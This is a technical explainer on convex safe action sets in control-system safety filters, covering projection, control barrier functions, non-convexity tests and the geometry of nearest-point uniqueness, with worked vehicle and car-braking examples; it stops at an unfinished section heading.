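# Convex safe action sets in safe control: why they are used and what they cost

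## Safeguards, safe actions and convex sets

In control engineering, a safeguard, also called a safety filter or shield, is a component that sits between a controller and the machine it steers and changes any command that would lead to harm. Engineers build safeguards for robots, cars, aircraft and power systems. Demand has grown with reinforcement learning, which trains controllers by trial and error, because it is usually hard to prove anything about the resulting neural network. Many safeguards pick their substitute commands from a convex set, roughly a set without dents or holes. That shape makes the closest safe command unique and quick to compute. A convex set also tends to leave out some safe commands, and how much this matters depends on the machine, the obstacle and the way the engineer chose the set.

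### The control loop

Control runs in a loop that repeats at every time step, often many times a second. Each pass starts from the state x, the list of quantities that describe the system now, such as position and speed. A policy, often a neural network, maps x to a proposed action u, such as a thrust or an acceleration. The safeguard takes x and u and outputs the action that the system carries out, which moves the system to a new state. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the safeguard two jobs in order of priority: keep the system safe, and otherwise stay as close as possible to the proposed action.

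Much of the safeguard's appeal is that it doesn't depend on how the policy chooses actions. An engineer can verify the safeguard once and then retrain or replace the policy without repeating the proof. The policy can even be a human pilot. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student F-16 pilot who passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona in May 2016. His jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground-collision avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled the jet up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

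### Judging an action by what can follow it

Checking only whether an action causes a violation at the next instant is not enough to keep a system safe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car moving toward a wall at 100 miles per hour from two feet away. The car has not hit anything, so it still meets the safety requirement, but no pedal position can prevent the crash.

Suppose the brakes can slow the car by at most b = 8 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road. From speed v, the car needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, which is about 125 metres at 100 miles per hour. If d is the distance to the wall, the right safety test is therefore d ≥ v²/(2b), which is much stricter than d ≥ 0.

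If the car brakes fully from any state that meets this condition, its distance to the wall and its stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so the condition continues to hold. Control theorists call a set of states control invariant if, in each of its states, some allowed action keeps the next state in the set. A safe state set is a control invariant set whose states all respect the safety limits. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, put invariance at the centre of safety because some states satisfy every constraint now but lead to a violation that no action can prevent. Real systems also face wind, worn motors and model errors. Engineers represent these as a disturbance with known bounds, and call the set robust if it remains control invariant for every disturbance within those bounds.

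Finding some safe state set is easy. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, point out that a robot at rest in a free spot can stay safe forever by never moving, so the collision-free resting positions form a safe set, but a robot confined to them can't do useful work. They recall prototype self-driving cars that failed to secure a safe merge onto a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead. Engineers want a large safe state set, ideally the largest, which contains every state from which some policy could stay safe. According to Schoellig and colleagues, the standard way to compute it uses a grid over all states, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Engineers therefore often settle for a smaller set.

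Once there is a safe state set S, the safe action set in state x follows from it:

A(x) = {u in U : every possible next state lies in S}

Here U is the set of actions the machine can perform, and "every possible" covers all disturbances within the bounds. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition of this form. The set of safe actions changes with the state. At 100 miles per hour and exactly 125 metres from the wall, the car's only safe action is full braking. A kilometre away, any pedal position is safe for the next tenth of a second.

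Checking one step at a time with this formula keeps the system safe indefinitely. An action from A(x) leads to a state in S, and because S is control invariant, that state also has at least one safe action, so one is always available. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) obtain a similar guarantee by induction in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The guarantee holds only if the model of the system covers everything relevant to safety that the real machine and its surroundings might do. Provably safe methods do not apply without such a model, according to the paper.

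### Replacement, masking and projection

Krasowski and colleagues classify provably safe methods by how they handle unsafe actions. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one that need not resemble it, such as a random one or the output of a backup controller. Masking restricts the policy to safe actions. Projection moves an unsafe action to the nearest safe one.

The case for convex sets rests mostly on projection, which is widespread where actions are continuous quantities such as forces or accelerations. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, write it as an optimisation problem that the safeguard solves afresh at every step:

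safe action = the v in A(x) that minimises ½‖v − u‖²

The double bars denote straight-line distance, and the factor ½ is there only to simplify the derivative. If u is already safe, the smallest distance is zero, so the action passes through unchanged. "Nearest" refers to the distance between commands, and Gros and colleagues warn that the nearest safe action may not be the best one for the task.

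### A vehicle facing a round obstacle

In a simple example, a vehicle stands at the origin of the plane. In one step it moves by u = (u₁, u₂), where each component lies between −1 and 1, so U is a square with sides of length 2. Straight ahead is an obstacle, a disc of radius 0.4 centred at (0.8, 0). The vehicle can always stop and stay where it is, so any position outside the obstacle is a safe state. An action is unsafe if the segment from the origin to u enters the disc. Touching the edge counts as safe, so the safe set includes its boundary and a closest safe action always exists.

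The test checks the whole segment because a vehicle can hit something between two time steps, a danger that Hsu and colleagues note for all discrete-time models. For example, the action u = (1, 0.5) takes the vehicle to a point 0.54 from the centre of the disc, which is outside the obstacle, but on the way the vehicle passes within 0.36 of the centre, which is inside it. A test of the end point alone would therefore accept this action.

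Two lines from the origin just touch the disc. The sine of their angle to straight ahead is 0.4/0.8, so they lie 30 degrees to either side. Every action outside this wedge is safe. Inside it, at an angle θ from straight ahead, the vehicle can travel a distance of

0.8 cos θ − √(0.16 − 0.64 sin² θ)

before it enters the disc. That is 0.4 straight ahead and grows to 0.69 at the edges of the wedge. All longer moves within the wedge are unsafe, whether they end in the disc or in the shadow behind it. Within the square, the unsafe region has an area of about 0.47 out of 4, so roughly 88 percent of the actions are safe.

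The methods of Krasowski and colleagues each treat the action (1, 0.5) differently. A replacement safeguard whose backup is to stop would substitute (0, 0), stopping the vehicle. Masking would have prevented the policy from choosing the action. Projection would change the action by only 0.07, to about (0.97, 0.56), and the vehicle would graze the disc.

The example simplifies a benchmark from *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025). In that benchmark, a massless point robot looks for the shortest path past three obstacles to a goal, and its actions are accelerations of at most 1 metre per second squared along each axis. Unlike the vehicle here, that robot must slow down before it can stop.

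### Convex sets and inner approximations

A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. A filled disc is convex, but a ring is not, because the segment between two opposite points crosses the hole.

An inner approximation of a set is a simpler set that lies inside it. For example, a square with its corners on a circle of radius 1 is an inner approximation of the disc within that circle. The square's four straight sides are easier to handle than a curve, but its area is 2 and the disc's is 3.14, so the square leaves out 36 percent of the disc.

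A square drawn around the outside of the disc would exclude none of it, but its corners would stick out 0.41 beyond the edge. If the disc were the set of safe actions, the safeguard would accept the unsafe commands in those corners and the machine would carry them out, which could destroy it. A square inside the disc only restricts how the machine can move. The verified set in Krasowski and colleagues' framework is therefore always a subset of the true safe set, so the check may reject a safe action but never accepts an unsafe one. Engineers call the exclusion of safe actions or states conservatism.

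Some conservatism arises before anyone chooses a shape for the action set. Schoellig and colleagues note that barrier functions, a popular way to describe safe states with comparatively little computation, generally yield only an inner approximation of the largest safe state set. With a smaller S, fewer actions pass the test. Predicting the next state has a similar effect. Walter and colleagues explain that engineers often cannot compute the possible next states exactly, so they enclose them in a somewhat larger set. Fewer actions keep this larger set inside S, so some safe actions may be rejected. These losses can be measured against the "perfect" filter that Hsu and colleagues describe, which uses the largest safe state set and overrides an action only if it could take the system out of that set.

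### Convexity as a "mild assumption"

The paper by Markgraf and colleagues, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in March 2026, compares two ways of training a policy together with a projection safeguard. It assumes that the safe action set is convex, so that the safeguard is "a deterministic operator", one that gives exactly one output for each input. In a convex set that includes its boundary, two actions cannot tie for closest to the proposed one. Without convexity, a tie can happen, for example when an obstacle is directly in the way. The minimisation then has two solutions, and something else has to decide between them.

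Markgraf and colleagues call convexity "a mild assumption" because safe sets are "commonly constructed as convex inner approximations in practice". They give the usual reasons for using convex sets: a few numbers describe a shape such as a polytope (a bounded shape with flat sides) or an ellipsoid (a stretched ball), the computation stays tractable, and the set has only one point closest to any given action.

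This argument is about what engineers do, not about whether the safe actions themselves form a convex set. Gros, who also worked on the later paper, had written with colleagues in 2020 that the safe set "can be complex and non-convex". They describe convex inner approximations as a method for cases where computing the set explicitly is too hard. The assumption is mild in the sense that many safeguards satisfy it by construction. But the fact that the practice is common does not show whether it has only mild effects on how freely the machine can move and how well a policy learns behind the safeguard.

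## When the set of safe actions is convex and when it is not

For some machines, the safe actions already form a convex set, so no approximation is necessary. An engineer can often tell this before computing anything, from how the next state depends on the action and from the shapes of the action limits and the safe state set.

### Safe states and safe actions

The safe state set S can be convex when the safe action set A(x) is not, and vice versa. Suppose the disc in the vehicle example is centred farther away, at (1.5, 0). Its near edge is then 1.1 from the vehicle, which can move forward by at most 1 in a step, so every action is safe. The safe action set is the whole square, which is convex, even though the safe state set is still the plane with a hole in it.

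A convex set of safe states can also produce a non-convex set of safe actions. For example, suppose a boat that moves one metre per step is half a metre from a long straight quay. Its action is its heading, from 0 degrees (along the quay) through 90 (straight at it) to 180 (back along it). The safe positions are those on the water side of a straight line, so they form a convex set. A heading of θ brings the boat sin θ metres closer to the quay, so headings up to 30 degrees and from 150 degrees are safe, while those in between cause a collision. The safe action set therefore consists of two separate intervals and is not convex.

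### Linear dynamics and convex limits

Suppose the next state x⁺ has the form

x⁺ = f(x) + g(x)u + w

where w is a disturbance from a known bounded set W. The functions f and g may be complicated, but at the moment of decision the state is known, so f(x) is a fixed list of numbers and g(x) a fixed matrix. The next state is then linear in the action, apart from a constant. Engineers call such a system affine in the action, or control-affine.

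For these systems, if S and U are convex, so is A(x). To prove it, let u and v be two safe actions and let z = λu + (1 − λ)v be any point on the segment between them, with λ between 0 and 1. Since U is convex, the machine can perform z. For every disturbance w in W,

f(x) + g(x)z + w = λ[f(x) + g(x)u + w] + (1 − λ)[f(x) + g(x)v + w]

Both square brackets are states in S, because u and v are safe under every disturbance. The left side lies on the segment between them, so it is in S too. This holds for every w, so z is safe.

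The disturbance set W doesn't have to be convex, since the proof compares u and v under the same disturbance. The proof also covers a machine whose matrix g(x) is uncertain, for example from a worn motor, because it applies to each possible matrix separately.

If S is a polytope, written as the states with Lx ≤ l, the safe action set even has an explicit formula. It contains the actions in U with

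L g(x)u ≤ l − L f(x) − m

where m lists, row by row, the largest value that Lw can take. The worst disturbance just pushes each flat side inward. *Safe Non-Stochastic Control of Control-Affine Systems* (2023) uses this step for limits that change over time, and also obtains a convex set of actions.

The dynamics of many real machines are not affine in the action over a whole time step. Walter and colleagues replace the dynamics near the current state with a linear model plus a noise term, drawn from a zonotope (a centrally symmetric polytope) large enough to cover the model's error. The proof then applies to the model. The machine's true safe action set may still be non-convex, in which case the noise term makes the model's safe set convex by excluding some safe actions.

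All this assumes that S is convex. If the system is also linear in the state, x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w, and the limits on states and actions are convex, then the largest control invariant set is automatically convex. Any two states in the set each have an action that keeps the system in the set. At a state between them, the corresponding mixture of the two actions leads to a state between two states of the set, whatever the disturbance. The convex hull, the smallest convex set containing the original, is therefore also control invariant, and it respects the limits because they are convex. Since the original set was already the largest such set, it must equal its hull.

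*Geometric control of algebraic systems* (Legat and Jungers, 2021) makes the same point for continuous time. *Polyhedral Control Design* (Houska, Müller and Villanueva, 2024) makes it for robust control tubes, which are sequences of sets through which a controller can steer the state despite disturbances. If the limits and the disturbance set are closed and convex, taking the convex hull of every set in the tube gives another valid tube. Engineers can therefore search only convex sets without losing anything.

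Legat and Jungers work out a small case by hand. An object moves along a line, with its position x₁, its speed x₂ and its acceleration all confined to the range from −1 to 1. The largest control invariant set contains the states in which the object is not moving away from the centre, and also those with

|x₁| ≤ 1 − x₂²/2

This is the stopping distance of the car in front of the wall, with b = 1 and a wall on either side. The set is the square of allowed positions and speeds minus two curved slivers, where no action can prevent a violation. The slivers make up a twelfth of the square's area.

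Requiring convexity excludes no safe actions for such systems. If the exact set takes too many inequalities to describe, an engineer may still replace it with a simpler one, but any safe actions lost are then lost because of the simplification.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function produces a convex set of permitted actions even when the safe state set is not convex. It is a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe state set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For the disc in the vehicle example, h can be the squared distance from the centre of the disc minus 0.4².

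The basic theory uses continuous time, where the action determines the rate of change of the state, written with a dot: ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u. By the chain rule, h changes at the rate

ḣ = ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u

where ∇h is the gradient of h, the vector that points in the direction of its steepest increase. Safety means that h never drops below zero. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, start from Nagumo's theorem, which covers systems without a control input: the state stays in the set exactly when ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere on the boundary. Inside, the theorem requires nothing.

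A controller built directly on this theorem would do nothing until the state reached the boundary and then change its command abruptly, and it might chatter back and forth. Some earlier work required ḣ ≥ 0 inside the set as well, but then the state can never move closer to the boundary, which is far too strict. Ames and colleagues require instead that

ḣ ≥ −α(h(x))

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, with a positive constant γ. Then h may fall quickly when the state is far from the boundary, more slowly as it gets closer, and not at all on the boundary itself.

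Substituting the formula for ḣ gives the permitted actions:

K(x) = {u in U : ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0}

In the present state, everything here except u is a known number. The condition is therefore a single linear inequality in u, and its solutions form a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. If U is a polytope, so is K(x). This holds whatever the shape of the safe state set, because the condition contains only the value and slope of h at the present state. The safeguard finds the permitted action closest to the proposed one by solving a quadratic programme, which minimises a squared distance under linear inequalities (*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, 2025). Computers solve such problems fast. Ames and colleagues mention related controllers that ran at 200 to 1,000 cycles a second on a human-sized walking robot and on scale cars.

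*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) gives an example with a non-convex set of safe states. The state is a position and a speed, the action is an acceleration without limits, and the unsafe states fill an ellipse. In 8-second simulations from six starting states, the filter kept the system outside the ellipse, while an unfiltered run entered it. One of the six runs started on the edge of the ellipse, at a point where the acceleration has no immediate effect on the barrier function h. The filter cannot help there, but the system's own motion carries it away from the ellipse.

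The price is that the half-space condition is stricter than safety requires. In the vehicle example, let u now be a velocity. At the origin h is 0.48 and its gradient is (−1.6, 0), so the condition becomes

u₁ ≤ 0.3γ

With γ = 1, this condition permits 65 percent of the square. It forbids the velocity (1, 1), although a vehicle moving at that velocity would pass 0.57 from the disc's centre and never touch the disc. Any velocity is safe at the origin if the vehicle can change its velocity at any instant, because it can still turn away later. The condition matches the actual safety requirement only on the edge of the disc. A filter of this kind can also stop a vehicle in front of an obstacle that it could have driven round.

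A larger γ makes the condition looser, and when γ is at least 10/3, it permits the whole square. But a digital controller holds each command for a time step. With γ = 2, the condition permits (0.6, 0), and a vehicle that holds this velocity for one unit of time ends up inside the disc. *Control Barrier Functions for Cyber-Physical Systems and Applications to NMPC* (2021) derives stricter linear conditions that guarantee safety at all times, even though the controller checks them only at the sampling instants.

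The choice of h also matters. If h is the car's distance d from the wall, its rate of change is minus the speed v, which does not depend directly on the pedals, so the condition permits either every action or none. Ames and colleagues point out that this problem arises for any h that the action affects only indirectly. Here, h = d − v²/(2b) solves it. If a is the acceleration, then ḣ = −v(1 + a/b), and at h = 0 the condition correctly requires full braking. At 100 miles per hour and 150 metres from the wall, with γ = 1 per second, it already requires braking at 3.5 metres per second squared. This is cautious, because the car could accelerate for another tenth of a second and still have room to stop.

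### Control barrier functions in discrete time

Most of this convexity disappears when time advances in steps. There is no rate of change to work with, so the condition compares the values of h before and after the step:

h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x), with γ between 0 and 1

The next state, and with it the action, now sits inside h, so the whole shape of h affects which actions pass. For the vehicle at the origin, the condition works out as

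−1.6u₁ + u₁² + u₂² ≥ −0.48γ

Because of the two squares, this condition describes the region outside a disc around (0.8, 0), and that region is not convex. Without them, it would be the half-plane u₁ ≤ 0.3γ again. If the time step has length τ, the linear term shrinks in proportion to τ and the squares in proportion to τ², so the squares vanish in continuous time.

Usevitch, Paredes Salazar and Goel (2025), in *Computing Safe Control Inputs using Discrete-Time Matrix Control Barrier Functions*, explain that for systems affine in the action, the discrete condition remains convex if h is concave (dome-shaped). But a concave h, like a linear one, always describes a convex set of safe states. The usual functions for avoiding obstacles are not concave, and *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars* (2025) notes that the resulting problem can be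 non-convex even for linear dynamics. Agrawal and Sreenath, in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, therefore get a general nonlinear programme instead of the quadratic one. According to Usevitch and colleagues, solvers for non-convex problems take longer and offer few or no guarantees of finding the best solution.

### Obstacles and nonlinear dynamics

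Obstacles usually make the set of safe positions non-convex. A point is inside a box if it is on the inner side of every face, so it is outside if it is beyond any one of them. The safe positions are therefore a union of half-spaces, one per face, and a union of convex sets is usually not convex. The same is true of a disc, with one half-plane for each tangent line. With several obstacles, a safe position must be beyond at least one face of each. Three rectangles in the plane give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations of faces, although many of these may be impossible.

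Dynamics that are nonlinear in the action add curvature. A flat face in the space of states then corresponds to a curved boundary in the space of actions. Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis*, show both effects in a small example. The state starts at (0, 0) and follows

ẋ₁ = 4 + 2x₂u₁ + w, ẋ₂ = 1.7 + u₁u₂

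for one second while the action stays constant. Here u₁ lies between −1 and 0, u₂ between 0 and 2, and the disturbance w is at most 0.01 in either direction. A state is unsafe if 4x₁ + x₂ ≥ 14 and x₁ + 4x₂ ≥ 8, so the unsafe region is a corner with two faces. The system can reach it only at the end of the second, when the state is

x₁ = 4 + 1.7u₁ + u₁²u₂, x₂ = 1.7 + u₁u₂

give or take 0.01 in x₁. An action is safe if it leaves the state beyond the first face or beyond the second. The safe action set is the union of two regions, and the products of u₁ and u₂ give both of them curved edges. In this example each region is convex by itself, and only their union has a dent. For the boat at the quay, by contrast, the nonlinear dynamics alone were enough to split the safe set in two.

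Kochdumper and colleagues project onto such unions directly, using mixed-integer optimisation with yes-or-no variables that select a face. They need these variables only where the safe region is non-convex, so it is useful to know when that happens.

### The midpoint test

To prove that a set of safe actions is not convex, it is enough to find two safe actions whose midpoint is unsafe, because a convex set contains the midpoint of any two of its points. *Lower Bounds for Convexity Testing* (2024) remarks that three membership queries suffice to verify non-convexity, one for each end of a segment and one for a point between them.

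In the vehicle example, the actions (0.75, 0.433) and (0.75, −0.433), where 0.433 is √3/4 rounded, are both safe. They lie on the two lines from the origin tangent to the disc, so the vehicle only grazes the obstacle, on the left or on the right. Their midpoint, (0.75, 0), drives the vehicle into the obstacle, almost to the centre of the disc. The safe action set is therefore not convex, and a safeguard that requires a convex set must exclude some safe actions in this state.

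The same test works on the example of Kochdumper and colleagues:

| Action (u₁, u₂) | State after one second | 4x₁ + x₂ (unsafe from 14) | x₁ + 4x₂ (unsafe from 8) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.625, 0.1) | (2.98, 1.64) | 13.5 | 9.5 | safe |
| (−0.625, 1.3) | (3.45, 0.89) | 14.7 | 7.0 | safe |
| (−0.625, 0.7), the midpoint | (3.21, 1.26) | 14.1 | 8.3 | unsafe |

The two safe actions take the state past different faces of the obstacle, but their midpoint takes it past neither. Since u₁ is the same in all three rows, the final state depends linearly on u₂ along this segment, so the obstacle alone makes the set of safe actions nonconvex.

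A nonconvex set can still pass the test. Suppose a small obstacle makes 0.1 percent of a square of actions unsafe. If an engineer draws pairs of safe actions at random, at most about 0.4 percent of the midpoints fall on the unsafe patch, so a hundred pairs will all pass at least two times in three. Testing gets harder with more dimensions. *Sample-based high-dimensional convexity testing* (2017) considers algorithms that are given only random points, each labelled as inside or outside the set, and that must never reject a convex set. Even to detect only sets that are far from convex, such an algorithm needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

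Choosing the pairs deliberately, with one action on either side of an obstacle, is better. Even then, a result applies only to the state where the engineer ran the test. One failed test shows that a convex set will exclude safe actions in that state. To show that this never happens, an engineer needs a proof based on the system's structure, like the one for linear dynamics and convex limits.

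## Why projection onto a convex set gives exactly one safe action

Using a convex set may exclude some safe actions, but it guarantees that every proposed action has exactly one nearest action in the set. The proof takes a few lines of geometry. It also shows where the guarantee fails for the vehicle in front of the disc, whose true safe action set is not convex.

### Existence

A nearest safe action exists if the safe action set is nonempty and closed, meaning that it includes its boundary. If some safe action is at distance r from the proposal, any nearer safe action must also lie within distance r. The safe actions within that distance form a closed and bounded set, and a continuous function such as distance always reaches its minimum on such a set. *Matrix Nearness Problems Revisited* (Noferini and Poloni, 2026) proves that a nearest point exists in every nonempty closed set, convex or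 not.

If the safe set excludes its boundary, there may be no nearest safe action. For example, if the vehicle were not allowed to touch the disc, there would be safe actions at distances of 0.21, 0.201 and 0.2001 from the proposal (0.6, 0), but none at 0.2, so there would always be a nearer one. Writing the constraints with ≤ instead of < avoids this.

An empty safe action set is a more practical worry. Every state in a control invariant set has a safe action, but the safeguard may work with a smaller safe action set than the true one. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* warns that several barrier conditions can conflict once the machine's limits are included, so that the projection has a solution in only part of the state space. Elsewhere, the safeguard has nothing to project onto and needs a fallback.

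A general-purpose solver may not make clear that no safe action exists. Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026), in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, point out that such solvers stop when a numerical error is small enough, which does not directly distinguish a failed computation from a problem without a solution. They give an exact test for a single linear safety condition with separate limits on each component of the action. The allowed actions then form a box, and it is enough to check the corner that does best on the safety condition. If that corner fails, every allowed action fails. Otherwise, their algorithm finds the safe action nearest to the proposed one exactly, after at most 2n breakpoints for an action with n components, or n if the proposed action is within the machine's limits.

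### Uniqueness

Suppose two different safe actions, p and q, are both nearest to the proposal u, at distance d. If the set is convex, their midpoint m is safe as well. The points u, p and q form a triangle with two equal sides, and the middle of its base is nearer to u than the ends are:

‖m − u‖² = d² − ‖p − q‖²/4

So m is a safe action nearer than d, which contradicts the assumption that p and q are nearest. Gutev (2026), in *Kirszbraun's Intersection Property and Nonexpansive Extensions*, derives uniqueness from the same property of midpoints.

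If the vehicle's policy proposes (1, 0), full speed toward the disc, the nearest safe actions are the two from the midpoint test, (0.75, 0.433) and (0.75, −0.433), both at distance 0.5. They are 0.866 apart, so by the formula their midpoint's squared distance from the proposal is 0.25 − 0.75/4 = 0.0625, a distance of 0.25. The midpoint is closer but unsafe, so it doesn't contradict the fact that both actions are the nearest safe ones.

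Suppose the engineer replaces the true set with the part of the square where u₁ ≤ 0.4. This set is convex, and all its actions are safe because the disc begins at u₁ = 0.4. The single nearest action to (1, 0) is (0.4, 0), which takes the vehicle up to the edge of the disc. The new set excludes the two actions that tied before, both of which would have taken the vehicle past the obstacle.

### Small changes in the proposal

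Projection onto a fixed convex set also never increases the distance between two proposals, a property called non-expansiveness. According to *Non-uniformly continuous nearest point maps* (2024), Phelps proved this in 1958 for Hilbert spaces, which include the ordinary space of actions.

The proof starts from a fact about angles. Let p be the action in the set nearest to u, and let x be any other action in the set. Moving from p a fraction λ of the way toward x stays inside the set, so it cannot bring the action nearer to u. Written out, this means

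2(u − p)·(x − p) ≤ λ‖x − p‖²

for every λ between 0 and 1. As λ shrinks, the right side goes to zero, so the left side cannot be positive. In other words, the directions from p to the proposal and from p to any other action in the set are at least 90 degrees apart.

Take a second proposal v with nearest action q. The same fact applies at both ends:

(u − p)·(q − p) ≤ 0 and (v − q)·(p − q) ≤ 0

Adding the inequalities and rearranging gives

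‖p − q‖² ≤ (u − v)·(p − q) ≤ ‖u − v‖ ‖p − q‖

where the last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality: a dot product is never larger than the product of the lengths. Dividing by ‖p − q‖ leaves ‖p − q‖ ≤ ‖u − v‖. (If p = q there is nothing to prove.) *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) gives essentially this proof, and calls the stronger inequality on the left firm non-expansiveness.

The vehicle's proposed actions (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01) differ by 0.02. With the convex set u₁ ≤ 0.4, the safeguard changes them to (0.4, 0.01) and (0.4, −0.01), which are still 0.02 apart. With the true safe action set, it changes them to about (0.754, 0.436) and (0.754, −0.436). These are 0.87 apart, more than forty times the original difference, and they take the vehicle past opposite sides of the obstacle.

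Projection onto a convex set is continuous. Walter and colleagues write that under projection the mapping location "can change abruptly" between unsafe actions on different sides of an edge of the safe set, but if the set is convex, this change cannot be a jump. When the proposed action moves past a corner of a polytope, the projected action slows down, stops or changes direction, but it never moves farther than the proposed action does. Such a change affects only the gradients of the projection, which matter when a policy learns through the safeguard.

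Gutev uses the angle to show that projection brings the proposed action closer to every action in the convex set, including the one that is best for the task, although the projected action need not be the best one itself. If the set is not convex, projection can move the action much farther from some safe actions. For example, the safe action (1, −0.6) is 0.61 from the proposal (1, 0.01). Projection onto the true set takes the vehicle to the other side of the disc, and the distance to (1, −0.6) grows to 1.06.

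### The converse

In Euclidean space, only closed convex sets have exactly one nearest point to every point in the space. Gutev attributes this theorem to Bunt (1934) and, independently, Kritikos (1938). Motzkin proved it for the plane in 1935. *Chebyshev Sets, Klee Sets, and Chebyshev Centers with respect to Bregman Distances* (2010) calls the general theorem the Bunt–Motzkin result.

In outline, the proof runs as follows. If a closed set is not convex, it contains two points x and y with a gap somewhere between them. Let B be a small ball in the gap, and consider all balls that contain B but have no point of the set in their interior. Their size is bounded, because a large enough ball containing B would also have x or y in its interior. Let c be the centre of a largest such ball. If this ball touched the set at only one point, we could shift it slightly away from that point, keeping B inside,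 and then enlarge it. But it is already as large as possible, so it must touch the set at two or more points, all of which are nearest to c.

Klee asked in 1961 whether the theorem also holds in infinite-dimensional spaces, which is a harder question. *Applications of Convex Analysis within Mathematics* (2013) proves that it does for sets that satisfy a stronger form of closedness, and for sets onto which the projection is continuous. Actions have finitely many components, so safeguards don't depend on the answer.

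The words "from everywhere" matter in the theorem, because a policy that respects the machine's limits only proposes actions in U, and each of those can have a single nearest safe action even when the safe action set is not convex. If the disc in the example is moved from (0.8, 0) to (1.2, 0), its near edge is at 0.8 and it cuts a shallow bite out of the right side of the square. The safe action set is not convex, since (1, 0.346) and (1, −0.346) are safe and (1, 0), halfway between them, is not. Yet each proposal in the square has only one nearest safe action. For an unsafe proposal, it is the point where the ray from the disc's centre through the proposal meets the circle. Only a proposal at the centre, which lies outside the square, would have many nearest points.

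In this case the projection is also continuous, although it can move two proposals farther apart. The proposals (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01) are 0.02 apart, and their projections are 0.04 apart. An engineer who replaced this set with a convex one would lose safe actions, even though the projection is already unique.

### Does a deterministic safeguard need convexity?

Markgraf and colleagues assume convexity so that the safeguard is deterministic. The uniqueness proof shows that convexity is enough for this, but the disc at (1.2, 0) shows that it isn't necessary. Even when two actions tie, a fixed rule such as "take the one on the left" gives exactly one output for each input.

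Ties are also rare. With the disc centred at (0.8, 0) again, they occur only for proposals on the segment from (0.8, 0) to (1, 0). At the centre, every point on the front arc between the two tangent lines is equally near. Farther along the segment, exactly two actions tie. The segment has no area, so a policy that draws its proposals from a smooth probability distribution over the square has zero probability of landing on it.

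For any closed safe set, the proposals with more than one nearest safe action have measure zero, the general version of having no area. Noferini and Poloni credit Erdős with the first proof, and Hajłasz (2020) gives a short argument in *Regularity of the Set of Points with a Non-Unique Metric Projection*. As a proposal moves straight toward a nearest safe action, its distance to the safe set falls at rate 1, and the distance can never change faster than that. If the distance has a gradient at the proposal, the gradient must therefore point directly away from each nearest action, so there can be only one. Because its rate of change is bounded, the distance has a gradient almost everywhere.

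Ties, meaning proposed actions with more than one nearest safe action, can matter even when they have measure zero. Hajłasz cites a result of Zamfirescu that for most compact sets, in a technical sense of "most", every neighbourhood of every point contains ties. The sets in engineering usually have finitely many smooth sides, and their ties lie on a few curves or surfaces. Even then, the task may lead a policy to propose a tie. If the goal is directly behind the obstacle, for example, the obvious action to propose is (1, 0), which is a tie.

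More important, no tie-breaking rule can make the safeguard continuous at a tie. If p and q are both nearest to u, moving the proposal slightly from u toward either one makes that one the only nearest action. So some proposals arbitrarily close to u give p and others give q, and the tie-breaking rule doesn't apply to any of them. In the example, the rule determines the output for (1, 0), but the 0.87 gap between the outputs for (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01) remains. Slight noise in the proposals could then make the vehicle swing from side to side at successive steps, unless another rule keeps it on one side.

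Convexity therefore matters more for continuity than for determinism. When ties between equally close safe actions make the safeguard's output jump, every output is still safe, but the jumps affect how the machine moves and how well a policy can learn.

### Finding the nearest action reliably

Many optimisation methods search for the nearest safe action locally. They start somewhere, improve the action in small steps and stop when no small step brings it closer to the proposed action. If the safe set is convex, the action where such a method stops is the nearest safe action in the whole set. If a nearer one existed, every action on the segment toward it would be safe, and a small step along that segment would reduce the distance, so the method would not have stopped.

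Without convexity, a local solver may not find the nearest safe action. For the proposal (1, 0.3), the nearest safe action is (0.88, 0.508), a change of 0.24 that takes the vehicle past the disc on the left. On the right, there is another safe action at (0.62, −0.358), and no safe action in its immediate neighborhood is closer to the proposal. A local solver that starts on the right may stop there and change the proposal by 0.76, more than three times as much as necessary. If the solver starts from the previous step's solution to save time, its output depends on what the vehicle did before as well as on the current state and proposal, even though the nearest safe action is unique.

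A method that searches the whole set avoids this, but may take a long time. Noferini and Poloni mention that some nearest-point problems for matrices are easy, while even deciding whether certain sets of matrices contain a singular one is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known. Mestres, Allibhoy and Cortés (2023) note in *Regularity Properties of Optimization-Based Controllers* that interior-point methods solve the common convex problems, including quadratic programmes, in polynomial time. Some non-convex sets are also easy to handle. In the plane, for example, a computer can compare the solutions on both sides of a disc.

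### Other ways to measure distance

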